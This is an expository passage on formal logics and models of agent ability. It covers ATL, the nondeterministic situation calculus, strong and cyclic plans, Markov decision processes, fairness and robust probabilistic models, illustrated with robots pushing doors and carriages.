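*Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) describes two robots that push the same carriage around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 pushes clockwise and robot 2 pushes anticlockwise with equal force. The carriage moves one position if exactly one of them pushes, and stays where it is if both push or both wait.

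Together the robots can move the carriage to any position, for example if robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits. Neither robot alone can ensure that the carriage reaches a different position, because the other may always do the same thing, which leaves the carriage in place. But if the carriage starts at 0, robot 1 can keep it out of position 1 by waiting when it is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2. From 0 the carriage can then only stay or move to 2, and from 2 it can only stay or return to 0.

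The example also shows that an agent may be unable to force a goal even though its opponent can't prevent it. Robot 1 can't ensure that the carriage stays still on the next move, because robot 2 may do the opposite of whatever robot 1 does. Robot 2 can't ensure that the carriage moves, because robot 1 may do the same as robot 2. If robot 1 chose its action by tossing a coin and robot 2 couldn't see the result, robot 1 would have an even chance of keeping the carriage still, which isn't enough to count as forcing it.

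ATL also distinguishes two meanings that a single English sentence can have. Jamroga describes robots that rescue people from a burning house. "The robots can rescue all the people" may mean that for each person, the robots have a strategy that brings that person to safety, or that they have one strategy that brings everyone to safety. If there is time to save either of two people but not both, only the first claim is true. So an agent that can force each of two goals separately may be unable to force both together.

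### Separating actions from responses

Calculating what an agent can force requires a precise description of its actions and their possible results. De Giacomo and Lespérance provide one in their nondeterministic situation calculus. The situation calculus is a much older logical language for actions and change, in which a situation is a history of everything that has happened so far. In its standard form, each action has exactly one result. De Giacomo and Lespérance keep this rule but add a parameter, *e*, to every action for the environment's response. The robot chooses *push*, the environment chooses *e*, and the complete action is *push(opens)* or *push(stays shut)*.

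They write *Poss* for the condition under which a complete action can occur and *Poss_ag* for the condition under which the agent can perform its part. The two requirements on responses, which the robot example already obeys, then have a short formal statement for every action A and situation s:

- Independence: if *Poss(A(e), s)* for some response e, then *Poss_ag(A, s)*.
- Existence: if *Poss_ag(A, s)*, then *Poss(A(e), s)* for at least one response e.

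With the extra parameter, we can say "some" about actions and "all" about responses in the same formula. De Giacomo and Lespérance first use it to define what follows from a fixed series of actions. *CertainlyAfter(A, φ, s)* means that φ holds in every situation that can result if the agent does A in s, while *PossiblyAfter(A, φ, s)* means that φ holds in at least one of them. After one push, the robot is possibly inside but not certainly inside. If every action had only one possible response, the two would be equivalent for any action the agent can perform.

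*CertainlyAfter* can hold for a sequence of actions even if the agent might be unable to complete it. Suppose that an agent stands at position 0 of a track. It can go forward, which moves it one or two places, and it can go back exactly one place unless it is at 0. If the agent tries the sequence "forward, back, back" and the first move covers two places, it ends at 0. If the first move covers only one, the agent is at 0 after the first step back and can't take the second. Every completed execution ends at 0, so *CertainlyAfter* holds for being at 0, even though the agent may get stuck before the last step. De Giacomo and Lespérance therefore say that a sequence forces a result only if the result is certain afterwards and the agent can carry out every step however the environment responds. They compare this to the difference between a program that gives the right answer if it finishes and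 one that also always finishes.

### Forcing a goal, and putting it off forever

An agent that sees the responses doesn't have to commit itself to a fixed sequence. De Giacomo and Lespérance define what it can force with a predicate, *AgtCanForce(Goal, s)*. It holds if and only if s belongs to every set P of situations that meets two conditions:

1. P contains every situation in which the goal holds.
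2. P contains a situation whenever the agent can perform some action there such that every possible response leads to a situation in P.

Logicians call the smallest such set a least fixed point. It is "fixed" because applying the conditions again adds nothing to it, and "least" because it contains only what the conditions require.

We need the smallest set because larger ones would count some agents as able to achieve a goal they never reach. Suppose the robot has no ramp. If it pushes from outside, it ends up either inside or outside again. Concluding from this that it can get in would be circular, because the outside case assumes that it can get in from there. If we describe situations by their states, exactly three sets satisfy the conditions: one with only "inside", one with "inside" and "outside", and one with all three states. The second set corresponds to the circular argument. The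 third includes the pit because a robot that idles there never leaves the set. Only "inside" belongs to all three sets, so it is the only state from which the robot can guarantee the goal.

The smallest set contains the situations where the goal holds, plus each situation where some action leads only to situations already in the set. Following these actions therefore always reaches the goal eventually. De Giacomo and Lespérance define *AgtCanForceBy* in the same way for a particular strategy, with a special "stop" action for when the agent has finished. They point out that a strategy that defers the goal forever can't satisfy the definition.

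For goals such as never being in the pit, putting things off is harmless, and logicians use the largest set instead. They start with all the states outside the pit and remove any from which the robot can't be sure of staying in the set. In the robot example they remove nothing, because a robot outside the pit can push, which never leads to the pit.

### The track example

De Giacomo and Lespérance give a strategy for reaching any destination on the track: go forward while short of it, go back when past it, and stop on arrival. Suppose the agent starts at 0 and the destination is 3. The environment decides whether each forward move covers one place or two, so there are five possible runs:

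- 0, 1, 3
- 0, 2, 3
- 0, 1, 2, 3
- 0, 2, 4, 3
- 0, 1, 2, 4, 3

The agent always reaches its destination within four moves. It takes all four when the environment first advances it one place at a time and then makes it overshoot.

No fixed sequence of actions guarantees that the agent ends at 3. Any such sequence needs at least one forward move to leave 0, and if that move covers two places instead of one, the agent ends one place further along. The strategy works because the agent goes back only if it has overshot.

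In a variant of the track, a forward move can cover any number of places. The same strategy still always succeeds, since the agent reaches or passes 3 after at most three forward moves and then walks back. But we can't set a limit on the number of moves in advance, because the first one may carry the agent arbitrarily far past 3. When each action has only finitely many possible responses, however, any strategy that is sure to succeed has a longest possible run.

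### Computing the winning states

We can find all the states from which an agent can force a goal by working backwards. Stage 0 contains the states where the goal already holds. At each later stage, we add every state in which some action leads only to states we have already found, whatever the environment does. We stop when a stage adds nothing new. Jamroga gives this as the standard algorithm for checking ATL, with the same backward step for a coalition.

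For the robot without the ramp, we start with a set containing only "inside" and look for states to add. From outside, a push may leave the robot outside and a jump may end in the pit, and neither state is in the set. A robot in the pit stays there. So stage 1 adds nothing, and the robot can't guarantee getting inside from any state except "inside".

With the ramp, a robot that is two moves up is sure to be inside after its next move, so stage 1 adds that state. Stage 2 adds the state in which it is one move up, and stage 3 adds "outside", since the first move onto the ramp always succeeds. No stage adds the pit. The table shows the new states at each stage for both the ramp and the track.

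| Stage | Robot without the ramp | Robot with the ramp | Track, destination 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inside | inside | 3 |
| 1 | none | two moves up | 4 |
| 2 | | one move up | 2, 5 |
| 3 | | outside | 1, 6 |
| 4 | | none | 0, 7 |

The stage at which a state first appears is the smallest number of moves within which the agent can guarantee success from that state. So no strategy for the track can guarantee success from 0 in fewer than four moves. The state with the robot outside first appears at stage 3, so the robot can't guarantee getting inside within two moves, even with the ramp.

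The agent can also use the stages to decide what to do, by choosing an action that is sure to take it to a lower stage. Staying among the winning states isn't enough. If the robot with the ramp pushes the door and the door stays shut, it is still in a winning state because it can still use the ramp, so it could push forever without ever getting in. Pushing forever would still show that the ATL formula *⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F inside* is true, which means that the robot can make sure it is always able to get in. This is because the inner operator allows the robot to switch to a different strategy later, even if it never does. Jamroga describes a variant of the logic in which agents can't change a strategy once they have chosen it, so pushing forever would no longer show that the formula is true, although taking the ramp would.

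Jamroga applies the calculation to a larger example, in which three workers operate a cargo rocket between London and Paris. The model has twelve states. Worker 1 can load, unload and fly the rocket, worker 2 can unload, and worker 3 can load and refuel. Workers 1 and 3 can force the cargo to reach Paris from all twelve states. Workers 1 and 2 can do so from only eight, since neither can refuel. Worker 3 can keep the cargo in Paris forever from just one state, in which the cargo is in Paris and the rocket is in London with an empty tank, because nobody else can refuel the rocket to fetch the cargo.

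### Strong plans and reactive synthesis

Planning researchers use the term "strong plan" for a strategy that enforces a goal. They usually describe each action by a condition for performing it and a list of its alternative effects. De Giacomo and Lespérance translate such descriptions into their calculus by numbering the effects and treating the environment's response as the choice of a number. They prove that the strong plans for a goal are exactly the strategies that satisfy *AgtCanForceBy*. The logical and planning definitions therefore agree about when an agent that can see the current state can force its way to a goal state. Lespérance (2024) adds in his lecture slides, *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, that planners may instead want a strong cyclic plan, which guarantees the goal under a fairness assumption.

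Many goals concern an agent's behaviour over a whole run rather than reaching a particular state. A lift controller, for example, should answer every call, however long it runs, and never open the doors between floors. Engineers can write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In reactive synthesis, they try to construct a program that satisfies such a requirement for every sequence of inputs. The program is the agent, and whatever supplies the inputs is the environment.

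Such a program must choose its outputs before it sees later inputs, which can make a requirement impossible to meet. Suppose a program must announce each day whether a customer will call the next day. For every sequence of calls there is a correct sequence of announcements, but no program can be sure of producing it. Synthesis therefore requires one strategy that works for all inputs, which is stronger than requiring that a suitable output exist for each input sequence.

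Alur and colleagues show that this is the same problem as checking a formula of the form *⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ*, where ψ can be any LTL requirement, in a model that allows all possible inputs and outputs. Such formulas belong to ATL*, which removes plain ATL's restriction that each strategic operator apply to a single "next", "always" or "until".

They also discuss controller synthesis, using the example of a gate at a railway crossing. A train may request entry, and the controller may grant the request, refuse it or delay its decision. After a grant, the train can enter or give up its permission. The controller can keep a train without permission outside forever by refusing every request, so the train can't force its way in. But the controller can't force the train to enter, because the train may never request entry. Once the controller has granted permission, the train can enter whatever the controller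 does.

The richer goals require memory. The robot on the ramp needs to know only its current state, and Jamroga proves that this holds for plain ATL in general, where a coalition that can force a goal with memory can also force it without memory. But suppose a robot can leave its base either to clean or to make a delivery, and then returns. If it must eventually do both, a memoryless strategy fails because it always chooses the same job from the base.

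### How hard it is to find out

Alur and colleagues show that, for plain ATL, the running time of the backward calculation grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. This is no worse than for the older logics, which can't express forcing.

But models are often enormous. A description with 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ possible states, or about a billion, and each extra feature doubles the number. Extra agents add transitions too. If ten agents have five actions each, a single state has 5¹⁰ combinations of moves, or almost ten million. So a problem that is easy relative to a complete list of states and transitions can be very hard relative to the short description from which an engineer would start. Jamroga summarises the main results for the worst case:

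| Problem | Size of the input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | complete list of transitions | P-complete |
| ATL | compact description of the system | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL*, strategies without memory | complete list of transitions | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL*, strategies with memory | complete list of transitions | 2EXPTIME-complete |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. EXPTIME allows time that grows exponentially, and 2EXPTIME allows an exponential of an exponential, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n. That number is about 18 billion billion for n = 6 and has more than 300 digits for n = 10. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

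Synthesis from unrestricted LTL requirements is in the last of these classes. In practice, we can expect to determine whether a robot can guarantee reaching a place on a moderately sized map, but synthesis from a long list of requirements about its behaviour over time may be too hard for any computer. These are worst-case limits, and particular problems may be much easier. Alur and colleagues note that engineers can adapt existing symbolic model checkers, which handle whole sets of states at once instead of one by one.

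Regression makes it possible to reason about a fixed sequence of actions without tracing every execution. It turns a question about a later situation into an equivalent one about the initial situation. For example, the agent on the track may be at 2 after a forward move if and only if it is at 0 or 1 now. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that regression works for *CertainlyAfter*, *PossiblyAfter* and their test of whether a sequence forces a result. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, rely on regression to study which actions certainly or possibly caused an effect in the nondeterministic situation calculus. They point out that the number of possible executions grows exponentially with the number of actions whose result is uncertain. With two responses to each action, 20 actions have about a million executions.

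*AgtCanForce* is harder because its definition refers to all sets of situations, and no algorithm can settle every question of that kind. De Giacomo and Lespérance show that if there are only finitely many objects, a computer can always decide whether the agent can force the goal and, if so, construct a strategy.

### What a guarantee is worth

The best argument for this view of ability is that a guarantee requires no probabilities. If a strategy works against every response in the model, we don't need to know how often a latch sticks or how a new machine will fail. The strategy also works if the responses are random, whatever their probabilities, or if an opponent chooses them. Past frequencies would be a poor guide to an opponent, who would choose whichever response hurts the agent most.

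Alur and colleagues note that if a component can force a goal by itself, it can still do so as part of a larger system, because its strategy already allows for anything the other parts might do. But a goal that is merely possible for the component may become impossible once the other parts restrict what can happen.

A guarantee that a strategy will work covers only the environmental responses listed in the model. If the model omits the possibility that the ramp is icy, the calculation will imply that the robot can get in, even though it may slide off. Listing too many responses is safer than listing too few, because an extra response can remove an ability but never create one. Cautious modellers will therefore tend to conclude that agents can do very little.

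The main objection is that, on this view, the robot without the ramp cannot get in, however often it may push, just like a robot in front of a door that has been welded shut. If each push has an independent 0.2 chance of opening the door, the robot has an almost 99 per cent chance of getting in within 20 pushes, and the chance that the door is still shut after 50 pushes is about one in 70,000. Most people would say that such a robot can get in.

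As with the driver's flat tyre, a tiny risk can change whether an agent counts as able to achieve its goal. If the model includes a one-in-a-million chance that the ramp drops the robot into the pit, the robot's chance of success barely changes, but "outside" is no longer a winning state. The robot with the ramp then counts as unable to achieve its goal, just like the robot without one. By this standard, hardly anyone is able to make a cup of tea, because the power might fail.

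When failure would have serious consequences or there is a real opponent, it still makes sense to ask whether a goal is enforceable before relying on an agent to achieve it. But this is a weak reason to use "can" only for enforceable goals. Alur and colleagues allow for less hostile environments by adding fairness constraints to their models, which exclude runs such as one in which a communication channel returns wrong acknowledgements forever. An agent can achieve an enforceable goal, at least if it can tell which strategy to follow, but it can plausibly also achieve many goals that it can't enforce.

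## Ability in an environment that follows chance

Without a ramp, the robot can't guarantee that it will get into the room, but it almost certainly will if it keeps pushing the door. When the environment is neutral and its responses follow fixed probabilities, we can define an agent's ability as its chance of success under its best available strategy. Ability then comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how high that chance must be before we say the agent "can" achieve the goal.

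### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by its states, an initial state, its actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Rewards matter when some successes are worth more than others, but we can leave them out when the goal is only to reach a particular state.

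In the robot example, P(outside, push, inside) is 0.2 and P(outside, jump, pit) is 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the model, the agent can also see which state it is in.

Once we fix the agent's strategy σ, only chance remains, so each goal has a definite probability of success. The greatest probability of reaching a set of goal states T from a state s is

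*V(s) = max over all strategies σ of Pr(the agent eventually reaches T from s by following σ).*

If the robot always pushes, it stays outside forever only if every push fails. The chance that the first n pushes all fail is 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so always pushing gets the robot inside with probability 1. V(outside) is the value of the best strategy, so it equals 1 even though a robot that always jumps gets in with probability only 0.9.

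If an MDP has finitely many states and actions, some strategy attains the maximum. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that a memoryless strategy is enough.

### The equation for the best chance

We don't have to compare all strategies to find V, because it satisfies a recursive equation:

- V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state.
- V(s) = 0 if no run from s reaches a goal state.
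- Otherwise, V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

The last line averages the values of the possible next states for each action, and then takes the best action. For the robot it becomes

*V(outside) = max(0.2 + 0.8 · V(outside), 0.9),*

where the first term is for pushing and the second for jumping. The only solution is 1, because for any smaller value v, the pushing term 0.2 + 0.8v would be greater than v.

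Other problems have several solutions. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) points out that without a special rule for hopeless states, we could always solve the equation by giving every state the value 1. The correct answer is the least solution. Suppose the robot can't push but can wait outside or jump. The equation is then V(outside) = max(V(outside), 0.9), and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. The correct value is 0.9, since waiting never gets the robot inside. As with forcing a goal, a larger solution would count a success that the robot puts off forever.

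For the same reason, an agent can't simply pick any action with the highest value. Waiting and jumping both have the value 0.9, but a robot that always waits will never get in.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes value iteration, the usual way to find the least solution. We start with the value 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state, then apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. The values approach V from below. After n rounds, each value is the greatest probability of reaching the goal within n moves, so we can use the same calculation when the agent has a deadline.

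### How a deadline changes the answer

With one move left, the robot should jump, which gives it a chance of 0.9. With two moves it should push first and jump only if the push fails, for a chance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. With n moves it should push n − 1 times before jumping. This fails only if all the pushes fail and then the jump fails too, so the greatest chance of success is

*Vₙ(outside) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.*

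| Moves allowed | Only push | Jump at once | Push until the last move, then jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.9 | 0.959 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.9 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

A robot that only pushes does slightly worse than one that jumps immediately if it has ten moves, and slightly better (0.914) if it has eleven. If there is no deadline, always pushing is the only strategy that succeeds with probability 1, since any plan that includes a jump carries a small risk of ending up in the pit. The best strategy without a deadline is therefore memoryless, but with a deadline the robot has to count its moves.

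The robot needs five pushes on average. It makes one push and has to start again with probability 0.8, so the average number of pushes, E, satisfies E = 1 + 0.8E, which gives E = 5. But no fixed number of pushes guarantees that it gets inside.

Defining ability as success with probability 1 ignores how long success takes, so a claim that an agent has this ability may be useless to someone with a deadline. If each push had a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, a robot that kept pushing forever would succeed with probability 1, but it would need a million pushes on average. Few people would say that a robot with only an hour can get through such a door.

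### Strong cyclic plans and fairness

When planning researchers don't know the probabilities, they may look for a strong cyclic plan. Such a plan may repeat steps, but the agent can always still reach the goal by following it. "Always push" is a strong cyclic plan because after every failed push the robot is still outside, where the next push might work. Jumping at once doesn't qualify, because it may lead to the pit.

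A strong cyclic plan succeeds only if the environment is fair. Aminof and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "fair":

- Stochastic fairness: every possible outcome of an action has a fixed probability above zero, which may be unknown.
- State-action fairness: if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each of its possible outcomes follows infinitely often.

Without using probabilities, state-action fairness excludes some runs, such as the one in which the robot pushes forever and the door always stays shut.

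Aminof and colleagues prove that, when the goal is to reach a state, a strategy with finite memory succeeds on every fair run if and only if it succeeds with probability 1. If the probabilities are fixed, the unfair runs have a total probability of zero, so a strategy that succeeds on every fair run succeeds with probability 1. For the converse, suppose that some fair run never reaches the goal. In a finite model, this run eventually enters a group of states that the agent can't leave while following the strategy, and it keeps visiting all of them. None of them is a goal state, so the agent can't succeed once it is in the group. The run reaches the group in finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so the strategy fails with positive probability.

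Whether a strategy succeeds with probability 1 therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. We can conclude that endless pushing works without knowing the figure 0.2. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) uses this equivalence to find strong cyclic plans with the same method that finds strategies that succeed with probability 1.

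Whether an agent can achieve a goal that concerns the order of events can depend on which of the two kinds of fairness is assumed. Aminof and colleagues give an example with three places in a row: left, middle and right. The agent starts on the left and has only one action. From either end it always moves to the middle, and from the middle it moves to the left or the right. Its goal is to be on the left at some time and on the left again two steps later.

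If each direction has a fixed positive probability, the agent achieves this goal with probability 1, because every visit to the left gives it another chance to come straight back. The run "left, middle, right, middle", repeated forever, is state-action fair because both moves from the middle occur infinitely often, yet the agent never returns to the left in two steps. State-action fairness covers only the outcomes of single actions, whereas fixed probabilities also make every short pattern of outcomes occur if it keeps getting a chance. For goals that depend on such patterns, success on all state-action fair runs still implies success with probability 1, but success with probability 1 does not imply success on all those runs. Aminof and colleagues found three published planning methods that relied on the two kinds of fairness being equivalent. The methods are correct for stochastic fairness,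 but their designers had stated them for state-action fairness.

A planner can make different assumptions about different actions. In *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) let the user state which actions are fair, and under what conditions. If no action is fair, the planner has to find a strong plan, and if all are, a strong cyclic plan is enough. A user could also treat only some actions as fair, for example opening a latch that sticks, but not going down a corridor that a person may keep blocking.

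Ignoring probabilities can also lead to poor choices between plans. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes an algorithm that always prefers a strong plan to a strong cyclic one, even if the strong plan is much longer. If the door opened nine times out of ten, pushing it until it opened would take 1.1 moves on average, but a robot using this algorithm would still take three moves to use a ramp if it had one.

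### A door that gets harder to open

The agreement between fairness and probability 1 depends on the probabilities staying fixed. Suppose that the door jams a little more with each push, so that it opens with probability 1/2 on the first try, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Every push might work, so a planner that knows only which outcomes are possible would accept "always push" as a strong cyclic plan. But the chance that the door never opens is

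*(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29.*

Endless pushing succeeds with a probability of only about 0.71. If we assumed state-action fairness here, we would ignore runs that occur 29 per cent of the time.

An agent can have probability 1 of eventually opening a door even if each push is less likely to work than the last. If the pushes are independent and their chances of success are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that the door is still shut after n pushes is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. For independent pushes that might each fail, eventual success has probability 1 exactly when the sum of the chances grows without limit. The chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, so the probability of eventual success is less than 1.

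With the halving door, the robot also has no best strategy. Its chance of getting in is 0.95 if it jumps after one failed push and 0.9625 if it jumps after two. Each further push before the jump raises the chance slightly, and the chance approaches 0.971 without reaching it. But if the robot never jumps, its chance is only 0.71. This is consistent with the result that a best strategy exists in finite MDPs, because the number of earlier pushes now affects what happens next, so describing the problem would take infinitely many states.

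*Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) describes a similar case with a branching population. Each individual can either try to produce a target individual, which works with probability 1/3, or try to leave two offspring, which works with probability 2/3. The offspring then face the same choice. Trying for the target at once gives a chance of 1/3, and waiting one generation raises this to 10/27. Waiting longer brings the chance as close to 1/2 as we like, but no strategy reaches 1/2. In such cases, we have to define V as the least number that no strategy exceeds, not as a maximum.

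### Thresholds and logics with probabilities

We can turn the probability V(s) into a yes-or-no answer by choosing a threshold p and calling the agent able to achieve its goal if and only if V(s) is at least p. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot is able to get in within five moves but not within four, because its best chance with four moves is 0.949. Threshold accounts of ability in philosophy are similar, but they usually consider what happens when the agent tries or intends to succeed, rather than when it follows its best strategy.

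A threshold can also apply to the program an agent is actually running. *Agents, Actions and Goals in Dynamic Environments* (Novák and Jamroga) uses [τ]^ζ φ to mean that program τ fulfils goal φ with probability at least ζ. It classifies environments by the lowest such probability over all starting states. An environment is "ideal" for a program and goal if this probability is 1, "manageable" if it is above some positive ζ, and "hopeless" if it is 0. For a robot that has to follow a set path, the outdoors may be manageable but a crowd hopeless, because people keep getting in its way. The classification depends heavily on which starting states we include. If we include the pit, the robot's surroundings are hopeless even with the ramp.

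Other agents may also affect the outcome, and we may not be able to assign probabilities to what they do. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) defines the value of a game with both chance and an opponent as the greatest probability of success the agent can secure whatever strategy the opponent uses. The recursive equation for this value takes a maximum in the states where the agent moves and a minimum in the states where the opponent moves. Suppose a caretaker can hold the door shut whenever the robot pushes. The robot's value falls from 1 to 0.9, because it can no longer rely on pushing but can still jump.

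Probabilistic ATL, which Chen and Lu introduced in 2007, expresses claims of this kind. It adds a threshold to the strategic operator of ATL:

*⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥p φ is true if and only if coalition A has a joint strategy such that, whatever strategies the other agents follow, φ holds with probability at least p.*

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two companies that share a river. At each step, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. The water quality is low, normal or high. It rises if both companies treat their wastewater and falls if both discharge it untreated. If only one treats its wastewater, normal quality rises or falls with equal probability, high quality falls with probability 1/4, and low quality rises with probability 1/4. Otherwise the quality stays the same.

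Suppose the quality is normal and the first company always treats its water. If the other company always discharges, the quality has an even chance of becoming high at the next step. If it falls instead, it will sooner or later return to normal and have another even chance of becoming high. So the first company can eventually reach high quality with probability 1, whatever the other does. It can't force this in ordinary ATL, because the quality could stay low forever. It also can't keep the quality high forever, because the probability of that is zero if the other company always discharges.

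*Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends this approach to more complicated claims. It introduces a probabilistic logic that can also express everything in ATL and ATL*. Checking a formula in this logic is in the same complexity class as checking one in the corresponding logic without probabilities.

### When the agent's own capacities are uncertain

In an MDP, chance determines what happens after each action. But we may also be unsure which actions an agent can take. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) introduces the logic ATL-SA for this situation. Each agent has a capacity, which is the set of actions it can use. The model draws each agent's capacity at random at the start of the game, and it stays fixed until the end. Agents don't see their opponents' capacities but may infer them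 from the opponents' actions.

Ballot and colleagues illustrate this with an arm-wrestling match. The first player is right-handed with probability 0.8 and left-handed with probability 0.2. She chooses which hand to compete with, and she can try to intimidate her opponent first. The opponent has four possible profiles:

| Opponent | Probability |
|---|---|
| Right-handed, doesn't give up | 0.75 |
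| Left-handed, doesn't give up | 0.15 |
| Right-handed, gives up if intimidated | 0.08 |
| Left-handed, gives up if intimidated | 0.02 |

A good strategy for the first player is to try to intimidate the opponent and, if that fails, to compete with her own strong hand. She is then sure to win unless the opponent has the same strong hand and doesn't give up, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.63. She can therefore win with probability at least 0.37, so the ATL-SA formula ⟨1⟩^≥0.37 F win is true.

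The main difference from probabilistic ATL is that repeating an action doesn't give another independent chance of success. Suppose one robot in five is strong enough to open the door on the first push, and the others can never open it. For a robot picked at random, the first push works with probability 0.2, as before. But if it fails, so will every later push. Endless pushing now succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 1, and the best strategy is to push once and then jump, which succeeds with probability 0.92. We can't tell from the success rate of a single push which of these situations we are in.

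Ballot and colleagues apply the logic to computer security, where a defender may know that, say, 90 per cent of attackers are novices who can use only three particular exploits. Defending against every possible attacker may be impossible, but the defender can look for a strategy that keeps the system safe with probability at least 0.98. Checking whether such a strategy exists is NEXPTIME-complete in general, meaning it can take exponential time even for a machine that can guess a solution and only has to verify it. If the number of combinations of capacities is small compared with the game, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

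### When the probabilities are unknown

The robot's designer may know only roughly how often the door opens. Suilen and colleagues describe robust MDPs, in which each transition function belongs to a set of candidates. In an interval MDP, for instance, each probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. The usual aim is a strategy that does as well as possible in the worst case, so the recursive step becomes

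*Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min over P of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · Vₙ(s′).*

The agent chooses its action as before, but the calculation then uses the candidate probabilities that are worst for it.

Suppose a push works with probability between 0.05 and 0.4, and a jump with probability between 0.7 and 0.98. The robot has ten moves.

| Strategy | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Only push | 0.401 | 0.994 |
| Jump at once | 0.7 | 0.98 |
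| Push nine times, then jump | 0.811 | 0.9998 |

In the worst case, the last strategy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.95⁹, or 0.811. Pushing nine times before jumping is best for every pair of values in these ranges, so the robot can choose its actions without better figures, but the designer needs them to say how able the robot is. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot is able to get in under some of the candidates and unable under others, so the designer can guarantee only a 0.811 probability of success.

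Without a deadline, pushing forever still succeeds with probability 1, because each push has at least a 0.05 chance of opening the door. If the lower bound were 0, the door might never open, and the best guaranteed chance of success would be 0.7, from jumping. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers often require every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero because this makes the calculation easier. The requirement also rules out the halving door, whose chance of opening eventually falls below any positive bound.

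The unknown probabilities may be the same at every visit to a state or change between visits. Both assumptions lead to the same worst case if the probabilities for different states and actions are independent and the strategies on both sides are memoryless. The worst case is also the same for the robot with ten moves, because the lowest chance is the worst one on every push.

Treating the probabilities as independent can make the worst case much too pessimistic. Suppose the range comes from not knowing whether the robot is heavy or light. A heavy robot pushes well (0.4) but jumps badly (0.7), while a light one pushes badly (0.05) but jumps well (0.98), so no robot is bad at both. If it pushes nine times and then jumps, the heavy robot gets in with probability 0.997 and the light one with probability 0.987. The guarantee is therefore 0.987, compared with 0.811 if the probabilities are treated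 as independent. But dependencies like this make the problem harder to solve in general, and the best strategy may need memory, because the agent can learn which case it is in from the results of its actions.

We can also set a separate probability threshold for each environment. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) considers a commuter who must choose a strategy without knowing whether there is a strike or an accident that day. In each of four environments, the strategy must get the commuter to the destination in time with at least a given probability. If we knew how common strikes were, we could average over them in one model, but then a strategy that did very poorly on strike days could still have a good average because it did well on ordinary days.

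Berthon and colleagues believe they are the first to combine uncertain probabilities with the claims of probabilistic ATL. In the simplest version, every probability may differ from its estimate by at most ε. For the robot with ten moves and ε = 0.05, a push works with probability at least 0.15 and a jump with probability at least 0.85, so its worst-case chance of success is 0.965. Checking this kind of robustness takes polynomial time for a single agent that can see the state and only has to reach a goal. Claims about coalitions with limited memory and partial observation are harder to check.

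### How the notions of ability are related

We now have four conditions that might count as being able to reach a goal. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Some strategy forces the goal.
2. Some strategy achieves it with probability 1.
3. Some strategy achieves it with probability at least p, where p is between 0 and 1.
4. Some strategy might achieve it.

If the model lists every response that could occur, a strategy that forces the goal also succeeds with probability 1. Success with probability 1 meets any threshold. If a strategy succeeds with a probability above zero, at least one possible run succeeds.

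The reverse implications hold only under further conditions. If an agent might reach a state, it has a positive chance of reaching it, because a finite series of steps leads there and each step has a positive probability. But this chance may be far below p. For some goals about endless runs, success can be possible and still have probability zero, as when the goal is for the robot to push forever while the door stays shut. In a finite MDP, an agent that can meet every threshold below 1 can also succeed with probability 1, because a best strategy exists.

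If the goal has a deadline and every listed response has a positive probability, success with probability 1 implies forcing, because any possible failure would occur within finitely many moves and so have a positive probability. Without a deadline, success with probability 1 does not imply forcing, as in the example of endless pushing. The table gives the verdicts for getting inside, with a threshold of 0.95.

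| | One move | Ten moves | No deadline | Ten moves, with the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | no | no | no | yes |
| Probability 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least 0.95 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Possible | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the goal is to reach a state and the probabilities are fixed, a strong cyclic plan achieves the goal with probability 1. For richer goals, requiring success on every state-action fair run is weaker than requiring the agent to force the goal, but stronger than requiring success with probability 1.

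### Is any threshold arbitrary?

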